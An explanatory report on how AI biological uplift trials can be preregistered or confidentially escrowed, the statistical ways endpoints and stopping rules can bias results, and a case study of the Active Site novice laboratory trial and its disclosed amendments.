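# Confidential preregistration and escrowed protocols for AI biological uplift studies

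## Uplift trials and plans lodged before the data

An AI biological uplift trial measures whether access to an AI system makes people better at biological tasks. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups called arms, give one arm the AI system, and compare how well each arm does. The method comes from medicine, where randomised trials test whether drugs work. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. The interviews covered 16 studies. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and the median study had 110 participants.

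Researchers publish some uplift trials but keep others partly or wholly secret, because a detailed protocol could reveal a developer's private information or help someone cause harm. An outsider who sees only the result cannot tell whether the researchers chose their question before or after seeing the data. Researchers can reduce this doubt by lodging the plan with a trusted third party before the trial begins and letting authorised reviewers compare it with the report afterwards.

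### Two arms and an endpoint

In the AI arm, participants do the task with the help of one or more models. Researchers sometimes switch off the models' safeguards first so that refusals do not hide the models' capabilities. Participants in the control arm do the same task without the AI system. Paskov and colleagues heard of trials that allowed the control arm only basic internet search and of others that gave it human experts or different software. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the control arm could use, because a model may add a great deal to a search engine but almost nothing to a good tutor.

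An endpoint is an outcome a trial measures, and the primary endpoint is the one its main conclusion rests on. The choice of endpoint can determine a trial's main finding. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks and found the assisted novices 4.16 times more accurate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory and found no significant difference on its registered primary endpoint, completion of three core tasks (5.2 per cent with models, 6.6 per cent with the internet alone). Both findings can be true because answering questions on a computer takes different skills from keeping cells alive in a laboratory.

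Neither endpoint is what officials fear. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), points out that information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. Researchers cannot easily test the whole path, so they rely on what she calls snapshots.

The word "uplift" also presumes that AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for such experiments, therefore uses the neutral term "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

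### Why the result matters for release

Developers define some of their danger thresholds by how much a model helps a person, which is what an uplift trial estimates. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's CB-1 level for chemical and biological risk. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known weapon. The company judged that the model fell short of CB-2, at which a model would in effect replace rare experts.

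In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and judged its chemical and biological risk to be no greater than that of Claude Mythos 5. It therefore gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

Uplift trials are one of several inputs to such decisions. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a virology protocol trial and a trial on a catastrophic biology scenario, along with automated tests and red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported a similar mix of evidence. Based on that evidence, the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, and it released the model under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards.

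The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines one of Anthropic's trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The institute listed no reported trial for the other six developers it surveyed. Its outline of Anthropic's trial omits the primary endpoint and the rule for interpreting the result. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision on Claude Opus 4, and an outsider needs such details to answer.

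Governments want the figure too. Paskov and colleagues cite official documents that show this interest, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and guidance from the British and American AI safety institutes. They argue that a poor trial can do damage by creating either false confidence in a dangerous model or needless limits on a useful one.

### What a plan fixes and how a report can depart from it

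In an imaginary trial, a developer tests a new model on 200 students with no laboratory training. Half get the model and the internet, and the other half get only the internet. Each student has two days to write a procedure for growing and storing a harmless bacterium, and experts mark the procedures out of 100. The primary endpoint is the share of students who score 70 or more.

A trial's protocol is its full written plan, covering participants, tasks, arms, endpoints, sample size and procedures. The analysis plan is the part of the protocol that fixes which data the researchers will analyse, which statistical tests they will use and how they will interpret the result. In the imaginary trial, it commits the developer to counting all 200 students, including dropouts, and to treating a ten-percentage-point gap in the pass rate as grounds for stricter safeguards.

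A stopping rule is the condition, fixed in advance, under which a trial ends or continues. Here the trial ends when the last of the 200 students reaches the end of their two days, regardless of the scores so far.

Blinding means keeping people who could sway the result from knowing who was in which arm. The developer, for instance, strips names and arm labels from the procedures and shuffles them before the experts start marking. Participants in an uplift trial can rarely be blind, because they know whether they are talking to a model, and their expectations of it may change how they work. Paskov and colleagues note that blinding the assessors and analysts helps but doesn't remove the problem. Unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which arm, is a natural deadline for the analysis plan, because anyone who writes the plan later can fit it to the results.

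Outcome switching is reporting a different primary endpoint from the planned one without disclosing the change. For example, a developer might plan to use the pass rate, then find that it is 15 points higher with the model while average scores barely differ. The developer then reports the average scores as its main result without mentioning the original plan.

Selective reporting means publishing some planned trials, endpoints or analyses and leaving out others because of their results. For example, a developer might run a trial at three universities, find uplift at one, and publish only the results from the other two.

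*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists similar cases: a team that measures eight outcomes and reports only the two significant ones, and a team that doesn't report changing its primary analysis after an early look at the data. In a third case, researchers hide that they changed the primary outcome because too many participants scored near the maximum. The change itself may well be sensible, but the researchers should have disclosed it.

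Most of these examples assume researchers who hope to find an effect. In a trial of dangerous skills, a developer that wants to release a model has reason to hope for no uplift, while a group that campaigns on biological risk may hope to find some. A safeguard against flexible reporting has to work against bias in either direction.

### What a public plan lets a reader do

Preregistration means recording a dated study plan where the researchers cannot alter it, before anyone knows the results. The imaginary developer would post its protocol on a public registry on 1 March and admit the first student on 15 March. If the building later closed for a day and the developer gave every student a third day to make up for it, it would add an amendment, which is a dated change to the plan that states the reason.

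Under the fourth guideline in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers publish the protocol and analysis plan with their version history, report how closely they followed them, and justify any departure. Preregistration does not prevent departures, but it lets a reader find them by comparing the plan with the report. She can check that the main result still concerns the pass rate, that all 200 students are counted, and that the trial stopped when it should have. She can also distinguish the tests the researchers had planned from ideas that came from exploring the data, and give the latter less weight. If a trial began two years ago and never produced a report, she can find it by searching the registry.

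Secrecy removes most of this. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine had been published and four were under review. Proprietary or security concerns made publication unlikely for the other three. Even when developers do publish, one interviewee complained, their reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a long planning exercise.

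Readers can ask for a secret trial's plan only if they know the trial took place. Otherwise, they will mistake the published trials for all the evidence.

### Lodging a plan in confidence

The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw documentation as a matter of how much detail to give each audience, with options between full openness and full secrecy. Confidential preregistration is one of these options. It lets researchers prove that a plan exists and how old it is while keeping its content from the public. In escrow, researchers deposit the full protocol with a third party, which releases it only to named people or under stated conditions.

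1. Before the first participant starts, the research team deposits the complete protocol and analysis plan. Hazardous detail stays in, because reviewers cannot check a report against a plan with holes in it.
2. The team gets a dated receipt for that exact version. It can publish the receipt, which tells the public that a plan exists and gives away none of its content.
3. If the plan changes, the team lodges an amendment with the date and the reason, and the earlier version stays on file. Uplift trials will need this step often, since models change while trials are running. One of the interviewees had planned a study around a model that then began to refuse more requests after an update, and the older version was no longer available.
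4. Once the report is ready, authorised reviewers read it beside the plan and its amendments. They publish a short finding that the two agree, or that they differ in ways the reviewers can describe without repeating anything dangerous.
5. Rules fixed at the time of deposit control any further opening, meaning who else may see the plan, which parts of it, and when. A regulator might see the whole file on request. The public might see the endpoint and the stopping rule when the trial ends, and never see the task instructions.

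Confidential lodging fits awkwardly into existing guidance on open research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ranks transparency in three levels, each building on the one before. Researchers first disclose what they did, then make their materials accessible, and then an independent party verifies both. Confidential lodging aims for verification without public sharing, so everyone except a few reviewers has to take the reviewers' word.

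### Existence, adherence and completeness

A lodged plan might support three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A sound receipt can establish that a particular plan existed on a particular date. The date helps only if the reader also knows when the data came in, since a plan lodged on 1 March proves little about a trial that finished in February. The receipt does not record when the first participant began or when the analysts were unblinded, so someone has to establish both dates separately.

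Adherence is the claim that the report follows the plan, allowing for logged amendments. A receipt can't show this, so a competent person has to read both documents, and the plan has to be specific enough that a report could violate it. If the imaginary developer had written only that it would "assess the quality of the students' procedures", it could report the pass rate, the average score or the best ten procedures and satisfy the plan each time. Exact endpoints and tests leave less room for such choices. Checking adherence can also reveal selective reporting within a single trial. If the plan lists eight endpoints and the report gives two, reviewers can see which six are missing.

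Completeness, the claim that the developer left out no other trial, is the hardest to support because the evidence for it lies outside any one deposit. A developer could lodge five plans, run all five trials as planned, and report only the two that suit it. Reviewers who saw only those two would find that both followed their plans. The developer could also run a sixth trial with no plan on file, or lodge three plans for the same trial, each with a different primary endpoint, and open only the plan whose endpoint gave the result it wanted. To rule these out, reviewers need a count of every plan lodged and some independent way to learn of trials that never had one. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting unless the researchers also disclose the outcomes. For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, an unreported trial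 that found uplift may matter more than any fault in the reported trials.

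## How flexible endpoints and stopping rules change a trial's result

If the model in the imaginary trial is no help at all, the two groups of students will still differ a little, because chance will have put slightly stronger students in one of them. Researchers therefore calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about five out of every 100 trials of a useless model will give a false alarm. That rate holds for a single test chosen in advance. If a team runs several tests and picks one afterwards, its actual error rate differs from the one it reports, and it can push the result in whichever direction it prefers.

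### Five chances at a false alarm

Suppose the developer records five endpoints for each student: whether the procedure passes, its score, the number of serious errors, the time taken, and whether an expert thinks the procedure would work. If there is no real effect, each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding none. If the five tests are independent, the chance that all of them find none is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive. With ten endpoints, that chance is 40 per cent.

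Real endpoints overlap, since a student who passes also tends to score well and make fewer errors. This brings the chance of at least one false alarm down to somewhere between 5 and 23 per cent. Half of the false alarms also suggest that the model makes students worse, so a team that wants to show uplift can use only the other half. With five independent endpoints, its chance of getting a usable false alarm is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12 per cent. Drug regulators count errors in this one-sided way. The FDA, in a passage from *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, puts the accepted limit at a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works. It warns that extra endpoints or analyses can raise the chance well past that limit.

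The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Five endpoints tested at 0.01 each have a combined false-positive rate of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. Alternatively, the team can name one endpoint as primary and treat the others as supporting evidence.

A team can also change a trial's result by choosing which participants to exclude. Suppose 20 of 100 students pass with the model and 10 of 100 pass without it. The difference is significant, with a p-value of 0.048. The team then notices that one of the 20 had taken a microbiology course and excludes him. With 19 passes out of 99, the p-value is 0.066 and the difference is no longer significant. The exclusion may be reasonable, but a reader needs to know whether the team would have excluded him if he had failed.

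### Choosing the endpoint that misses

A team that hopes to find no uplift can exploit the same freedom. Suppose the model does help, and a trial has three independent endpoints, each with 60 per cent power, meaning a 60 per cent chance of detecting the effect. All three will be significant in only 22 per cent of trials (0.6³). In the other 78 per cent, at least one endpoint misses the effect, and the team can report that one as its main result. If the team had named a single endpoint beforehand, its chance of missing the effect would have been 40 per cent. Raising the power to 80 per cent reduces the problem, but at least one of the three endpoints would still miss the effect in 49 per cent of trials.

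Correcting for multiple tests makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. A Bonferroni correction for three endpoints lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167, which cuts the power of each test from 60 to about 43 per cent. A developer could therefore turn a positive result into a null one by adding a harsh correction after seeing the data, and still look rigorous. Critics of an OpenAI uplift study objected to its correction on similar grounds.

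Some fields reward null results, although most research on selective reporting concerns scientists who want positive ones. For example, experimenters like to show that their groups were alike at the start, because a difference casts doubt on the comparison. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) examined 250 articles on animal behaviour that reported such checks. Only four articles (1.6 per cent) reported a significant difference, though with random assignment about 5 per cent should have done so by chance.

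Economists run placebo tests, which apply their method where no effect should exist, such as to a year before a policy began. In *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023) collected these tests from 377 papers in 11 journals. By chance alone, 2.5 per cent of the tests should have been significant in the same direction as the paper's main result, but only 1.29 per cent were. The true shortfall may be larger, because some placebo tests presumably detect a real flaw. In *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process*, Snyder and Zhuo (2018) used a sample of nearly 30,000 such auxiliary tests and estimated that 46 per cent of significant balance checks in randomised trials disappear before publication.

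Two different fields show the same gap, but its cause is less clear. Researchers may leave out a test they ran, or they may adjust the data until the test comes out null, which Chuard and colleagues call reverse p-hacking. Chuard and colleagues looked for the cluster of p-values just above 0.05 that small adjustments might produce, and didn't find one. They think omission is the simpler explanation but can't rule out manipulation. All three studies concern side checks rather than main outcomes, and none covers AI. Still, the studies show that scientists' reports favour null results when null results are convenient, which is reason enough to guard against this bias in a trial that could delay a product.

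### Looking at the data early

Optional stopping means checking the results as they come in and ending the trial when they look right. Suppose the developer tests the scores after every 40 students and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. Even with only one endpoint, it has five chances of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates how fast the false-positive rate grows and how strict each test must be to keep the overall rate at 5 per cent.

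| Equally spaced looks | False-positive rate if each look uses 0.05 | Threshold per look that keeps the rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Testing accumulating data five times gives a lower chance of a false positive than testing five independent endpoints (14 per cent against 23), because each test includes all the earlier data. But a team that keeps collecting and testing data indefinitely will eventually find a significant result, even if there is no effect.

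Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, illustrate the danger of stopping early with a simulated trial in which the true success rate is 30 per cent in both arms. About 40 per cent of the way through, one arm had 45 successes and the other 29, out of 143 people each. The p-value was 0.042, so a team that stopped then would have announced an effect that didn't exist. At the planned end the arms were still 16 successes apart, but because each arm now had more people, the gap had fallen from 11 percentage points to 4.5 and the p-value was 0.212.

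Group-sequential designs allow early looks by fixing a boundary for each one in advance. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formal requirement. For K looks, with a standardised test statistic Zₖ at look k, the researchers choose cut-offs uₖ so that

Pr(Zₖ ≥ uₖ for some k ≤ K) = α

when there is no true effect, where α is the total error they will accept. Pocock uses the same cut-off every time, which for five looks means a p-value of about 0.016. The O'Brien–Fleming method divides a constant by the square root of the information collected so far, so it demands overwhelming evidence at first and relaxes later. With five looks the first needs a p-value of roughly 0.000005, while the last needs only about 0.04. A trial that runs to its planned end therefore loses very little by having looked.

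In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an example, 53 per cent of patients responded to one drug combination and 34 per cent to another, with a p-value of about 0.04. That would count as significant in a single analysis, but under a plan with five looks at the data, the p-value had to be below 0.0158. Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

These boundaries assume a set number of looks at set times, which real trials often miss. Alpha spending removes that restriction. The researchers lodge a formula for how much of the 5 per cent false-positive risk they may use by each stage, measured as the share of the planned data in hand. An O'Brien–Fleming-type formula allows about 0.3 percentage points for a look halfway through, or about 0.4 if the look slips to 53 per cent of the data. The team can't gain by shifting the date, because the formula fixes the amount allowed at every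 date.

Trials may also stop for futility, when the data suggest that continuing is unlikely to produce a significant effect. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial that planned to enrol 1,400 patients and stopped for futility after 1,151. Futility stops don't raise the false-positive rate, but they reduce power and can bias the estimate towards zero. These are drawbacks for a drug company, but a developer hoping for no uplift may welcome them. The stricter boundaries above don't protect against this, because they make a non-significant result more likely. If a model doubled the pass rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial that stopped at 20 students per arm would have less than one chance in five of detecting the difference.

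### Who may see interim results

A stopping rule is hard to enforce if the people running the trial know the interim results. Pocock warned that interesting but unconvincing early results could lead some doctors to drop out and others to continue half-heartedly, or even interfere with the randomisation. He proposed that a small committee, perhaps one statistician and one clinician from outside the trial, should monitor the results and share them in full only when they justified stopping. In at least seven of the 40 cancer trials he surveyed, investigators had presented early results in public.

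Medical trials now often have a data and safety monitoring board, which sees the interim results and makes recommendations to the sponsor. Ciolino and colleagues advise the board to treat a stopping boundary as a guide and weigh it alongside everything else the board knows about the trial. That discretion makes sense when patients' lives are at stake, but it makes the stopping plan a weaker check on the decision to stop. A board that overrides a boundary should record its reason before the sponsor sees the results.

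An uplift trial can divide access in a similar way. The trial team needs to see enrolment, dropouts and technical faults, which reveal little about the outcome. Scores by arm should go only to people with no part in marking, recruitment or the decision to release the model.

### Why "no significant difference" leaves uplift open

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each arm, about the size of Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, and the model raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. The standard error of the difference is then about 5.8 percentage points under the usual approximation. To be significant, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, which is more than the true effect of 10 points. Power is therefore about 40 per cent, so about six times out of ten, researchers would find "no significant difference" for a model that doubled the success rate. They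 would need about 200 people per arm to reach 80 per cent power.

A stricter significance threshold makes the problem worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, since false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. That is sensible for a company claiming that its product makes workers more productive, but it cuts the power of the 75-per-arm trial to about 14 per cent, so a model that doubled success would look harmless six times out of seven. The same guidelines suggest equivalence testing when the hypothesis is that an effect is absent or small, and uplift trials meant to reassure need this kind of test.

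Equivalence testing begins with the smallest effect of concern, which is the smallest uplift that would change the decision. The usual test checks whether the data are compatible with zero uplift. An equivalence test instead assumes that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of concern, in one direction or the other, and requires the data to rule out both possibilities. Researchers calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and check that all of it lies between the positive and negative limits. A safety decision usually needs only the upper half of the test, because reducing attackers' performance is not a reason to restrict a model.

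A rule-out threshold is the value that the top of the interval must stay below before the team can claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A rule-in threshold works the other way and commits the team to treating the capability as present. The imaginary developer promised stricter safeguards for a ten-point gap in the pass rate. If it uses ten points for both thresholds, its 200 students could give results like these:

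| Passes with the model / without (100 students each) | Difference and 90% interval, in points | p-value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 10 | 1 (−6 to 8) | 0.82 | Ten-point uplift ruled out |
| 17 / 10 | 7 (−1 to 15) | 0.15 | Inconclusive |
| 21 / 10 | 11 (3 to 19) | 0.03 | Uplift found, size uncertain |
| 30 / 10 | 20 (11 to 29) | below 0.001 | Uplift above ten points |

Neither of the top two results is significant, but only one is reassuring. A significant result isn't always alarming either. A trial with 1,000 students per arm could find pass rates of 14 and 10 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 6 points for the difference. The uplift would be real but below the level the developer had said it would worry about.

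Ruling an effect out takes a large trial. If the model gave no help, the imaginary trial would have about a 76 per cent chance of ruling out a ten-point uplift, and ruling out a five-point uplift with 80 per cent power would take about 445 students per arm. A team can avoid running a large trial by setting a generous threshold. With 20 people per arm and a threshold of 30 points, a model that doubled success from 10 to 20 per cent would have a better than even chance of passing. Lodging the threshold proves that the team didn't move it, but reviewers still have to judge whether it was reasonable.

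*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes thresholds of this kind in a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. For full marks, a developer must state which scores would rule a capability in or out and whether it set them before running the test. It must also state what evidence would have overturned its overall conclusion and whether it had lodged those conditions publicly or with a credible third party. The standard covers automated tests rather than uplift trials, but in one of its example answers, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One of those conditions is a novice uplift of 30 percentage points or more.

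Even with a limit of 30 percentage points on uplift, a developer could decide after seeing the data whether the result meets it, unless its plan says whether the estimate or the whole confidence interval must fall below the limit. If 35 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 25 points, which is below the limit. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 34 points, so the trial hasn't ruled out an uplift of 30.

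### What a lodged plan must fix

- One primary endpoint, and how experts score it. The imaginary plan would include the marking scheme, the pass mark of 70, the number of experts per procedure and the way they settle disagreements. *Principles and Guidelines* also asks for a minimum level of agreement between markers. If a team has to change the measure midway, it should report the result under both versions.

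- The analysis population. The usual choice is to count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the model. This stops a team from dropping inconvenient people, but it can hide uplift. If a fifth of the control students secretly used an equally helpful model, a true ten-point gap would shrink to eight. A plan that aims to rule out uplift should therefore add an analysis of those who followed their assignment, and define what following it means.

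- Exclusions. The plan lists the permitted grounds, such as earlier laboratory training, and someone who can't see arms or scores applies them. The report then gives the number excluded from each arm, the reasons, and the result with everyone put back in.

- The multiplicity correction. A team that will claim uplift if any one of several endpoints is significant needs to correct for the extra chances. A team that will claim safety only if every endpoint stays below its rule-out threshold doesn't, because one failure is enough to sink the claim. The plan has to say which claim the trial is for.

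- The stopping rule. This covers the maximum number of participants, the timing of any looks, the boundary or spending formula, the grounds for stopping for futility, and the names or roles of the people who see interim scores.

- Model versions and updates. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which version they tested and which safeguards were active. A trial plan should also say what happens if that version changes or disappears halfway. The team might pause enrolment, or analyse the students before and after the change separately, but it shouldn't choose between these after comparing their results.

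- The reading of each possible result. The plan gives the rule-in and rule-out thresholds, the confidence level, and the action that follows from each outcome. It needs an entry for "inconclusive", which in a small trial may be the likeliest result: the developer might keep the stricter safeguards until a larger trial reports, or release the model on other evidence and say so.

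## The Active Site trial: a registered uplift study and its amendments

Hong and colleagues recorded many of these points before they knew their results, and they disclose what they later changed. They ran their trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. One arm of 76 people had only the internet. The other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

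Participants worked on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Each task had a standard for success and a lower one, called a milestone, for partial progress. The primary endpoint was success in all three "core" tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four people with the models and five without them achieved it.

### What the team lodged and when

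The team filed two entries on AsPredicted, a website where researchers record dated study plans. It filed #235922 before participants began, fixing the primary endpoint, the direction of the test and the times of the random draw. If the team had later made cell culture the main result because it favoured the models, anyone with the entry could have caught the switch. But the team changed what counted as completing a task, which changed the meaning of the endpoint "completed the three core tasks" without changing its name.

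The random assignment needs its own protection, because a team can rerun it on a computer and keep the result it likes. A team that secretly drew 20 allocations and kept the best could expect its favoured arm to lead by about 1.9 standard errors on a trait it had measured beforehand. This is just below 1.96, the threshold for a significant difference in a balance check.

Active Site used a public source of random numbers to remove this choice. NIST, the American standards institute, runs a Randomness Beacon that publishes 512 fresh random bits at regular intervals, such as once a minute. NIST timestamps and signs each output and links it to earlier ones, so it can't quietly replace an old value. A trial team can use the beacon like this:

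1. The team registers the exact times of the outputs it will use, before those times arrive.
2. When an output appears, an independent statistician enters it into a published program as the seed, the starting number from which the program generates the whole allocation.
3. An auditor who later gets the participant list can run the same program with the same seed and check that everyone was in the right arm.

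The seed fixes the allocation only if the participant list is already final. A team that could reorder the list or drop a name after seeing the output could try different versions until it got an allocation it liked, so it should deposit the list beforehand too. Users also have to trust NIST. Science News' *There’s no cheating this random number generator* describes a newer beacon that spreads this trust across three independent institutions, which together run five interlinked records.

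Making a random draw auditable can make it harder to keep blinded, because anyone who has the list, the program and the seed can work out who was in which arm, unless the program also takes a secret input. Someone outside the team therefore has to withhold at least one of these until unblinding. In this trial the independent statistician loaded the allocation directly into the study database, which hid it from staff.

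Only two coordinators, who collected the samples, knew which participants were in which arm. They had no part in the design, scoring or analysis. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", and the team mixed samples from both arms before scoring them. However, the two arms worked in separate spaces, and the paper reports no check on whether staff had guessed participants' assignments.

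The team filed its statistical analysis plan as #249463 after the study had begun but before unblinding. The plan fixed the statistical tests, the groups of participants to analyse and most of the subgroup comparisons, so the team couldn't choose among these once it knew which arm had done better. The team could still use the combined results of both arms, and it chose one test because so few people had succeeded overall.

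The paper gives no date for unblinding, so readers have only the team's word that the plan came before it. A dated statement from the independent statistician would establish which came first.

### Four changes before unblinding

Hong and colleagues disclose four changes to the success standards or the tests. They also report that Advarra, an outside ethics board, approved the protocol and every amendment to it, so Advarra should have a second set of dated versions outside the team's control.

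Participants had to attempt micropipetting first, and on the second day so few were passing that the team added a lower standard for moving on. Anyone who hadn't met it by day 10 could move on anyway. The same rules applied to both arms, and because the staff were blinded, they could not have designed the rules around each arm's results.

However, even a blinded team could have predicted which arm an easier gate would help. It helps whichever arm is slower to pass, and anyone who thought that models help beginners would have expected that to be the internet arm. The internet arm was slower, with a median time to full success of about three days, compared with two days for the arm with models. The change may therefore have reduced the models' advantage in later tasks.

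The team also cut the required yield for the cloning milestone to a fifth of the original figure, to match the capacity of the kit it had supplied. It made this change before anyone had submitted a sample, so no results could have influenced the choice. The milestone is also not part of the primary endpoint.

Success in virus production is part of the primary endpoint. After the eight weeks were over, the team lowered the amount required for success to a fifth of the original. The team explains that it had given participants too little material and set the new threshold to match what its own staff could achieve.

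By then the study was over. Because the team was blinded, it could not pick a threshold to produce the gap it wanted between the arms, but it could still see how many people in total would pass at each threshold. That total affects the trial's power, so a team hoping for a null result could have kept a threshold that almost nobody could reach. Active Site instead changed to a threshold that more people would pass.

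Hong and colleagues report the result only under the lower threshold, although *Principles and Guidelines* asks for both versions. A stricter threshold could only reduce the number of people counted as completing the core tasks, which was five in the internet arm and four in the AI arm. Even if it removed all five and none of the four, the p-value would be 0.062, so the result could not have been significant under the test the team used.

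The original registration specified a z-test, which the analysis plan replaced with Fisher's exact test. The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when few people succeed, while Fisher's test uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts. If four people had completed the core tasks in one arm and none in the other, the z-test would have given a p-value of 0.022, against 0.062 for Fisher's test. The replacement was sensible because there were only nine completions in the whole trial. It did not change the conclusion on the primary endpoint, where the p-value is 0.64 by the z-test and 0.759 by Fisher's.

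The switch from the z-test to Fisher's test did matter for cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with the models and 42 of 76 without them. With that many successes, the z-test works well. It gives a p-value of 0.042, while Fisher's test gives the 0.059 that the team reported. If the team had kept the z-test for this outcome, it would have reported a significant benefit from AI. Either test could be defended, but the team chose without knowing the arms, and so without knowing how the choice would affect the result.

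Even a plan that named the z-test would have left the team free to decide later whether to apply a continuity correction, a small adjustment that many analysts use. The correction brings the cell culture p-value back up to 0.059.

The team had defined the treatment broadly, as access to the frontier models of three companies, so when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, the AI arm got both. The team didn't have to decide mid-trial whether to add new models, but the result describes a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

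### What a less constrained team could have reported

The team chose its preregistered analyses before the trial had any participants, its pre-specified analyses before unblinding, and its post-hoc analyses after seeing the results.

| Analysis | When the team fixed it | With models / without | p-value or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, all participants | Preregistered; test and one threshold changed before unblinding | 5.2% / 6.6% | 0.759 |
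| Cell culture, all participants | Pre-specified | 68.8% / 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | Pre-specified as a supporting analysis | 79.7% / 62.5% | 0.025 |
| Time to success in cell culture | Pre-specified as exploratory | About six days sooner with models | 0.02 |
| Success on a "typical" task, all five tasks pooled | Post hoc | 1.42 times as likely with models | 0.74 to 2.62 |

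A team that wanted to announce uplift could have led with the per-protocol set, the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. The headline could have been that AI raised novices' success in cell culture, a core laboratory skill, from 62.5 to 79.7 per cent. That would have been accurate, but a reader who hadn't seen the plan would have had no reason to suspect that the main endpoint had shown no uplift.

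The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it appears. Random assignment balanced the groups when the trial started with 153 people, but only 128 kept coming, and the models may have influenced who stayed. It is also the only p-value below 0.05 among the 12 in the team's main results table, which covers the primary endpoint and five tasks in two sets of participants. The team did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, on the grounds that each measures a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125.

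The tests were also one-sided with a threshold of 0.05, twice the limit that drug regulators accept. A two-sided test would give a cell culture p-value of about 0.10 across all participants.

A developer hoping for no uplift could have used the same data to say that novices with AI did slightly worse, citing the core tasks and molecular cloning (16 per cent with the models, 18 per cent without) and leaving out cell culture. It could also have dropped or kept people in the internet arm who admitted using AI, depending on which helped. Hong and colleagues found four such people among the 76 and report that excluding them changed none of the study's conclusions.

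The Active Site team reported the main result well. Their abstract gives the null finding on the primary endpoint first and labels the pooled estimate as post hoc. To produce that estimate, they fitted one statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They then used it to predict how much AI would help new participants on a new task of the same kind. The result was a 1.42-fold increase, with an 86 per cent probability that the true effect was positive. Pooling is a reasonable way to get more from a small trial, but the team turned to it because the planned analyses had produced so little information. They also chose the model from four versions, based on how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

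Two public accounts of the trial give results from its post-hoc analysis without labelling them post hoc. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, reports the core-task result and then gives a "best estimate" of between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which comes from the post-hoc model. It doesn't mention the much wider range for the preregistered comparison, from 0.24 to 2.62 times. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the figure estimates success on a whole task.

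Hong and colleagues also measured progress within four of the tasks by dividing them into 22 steps, and found the AI arm ahead on 21. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

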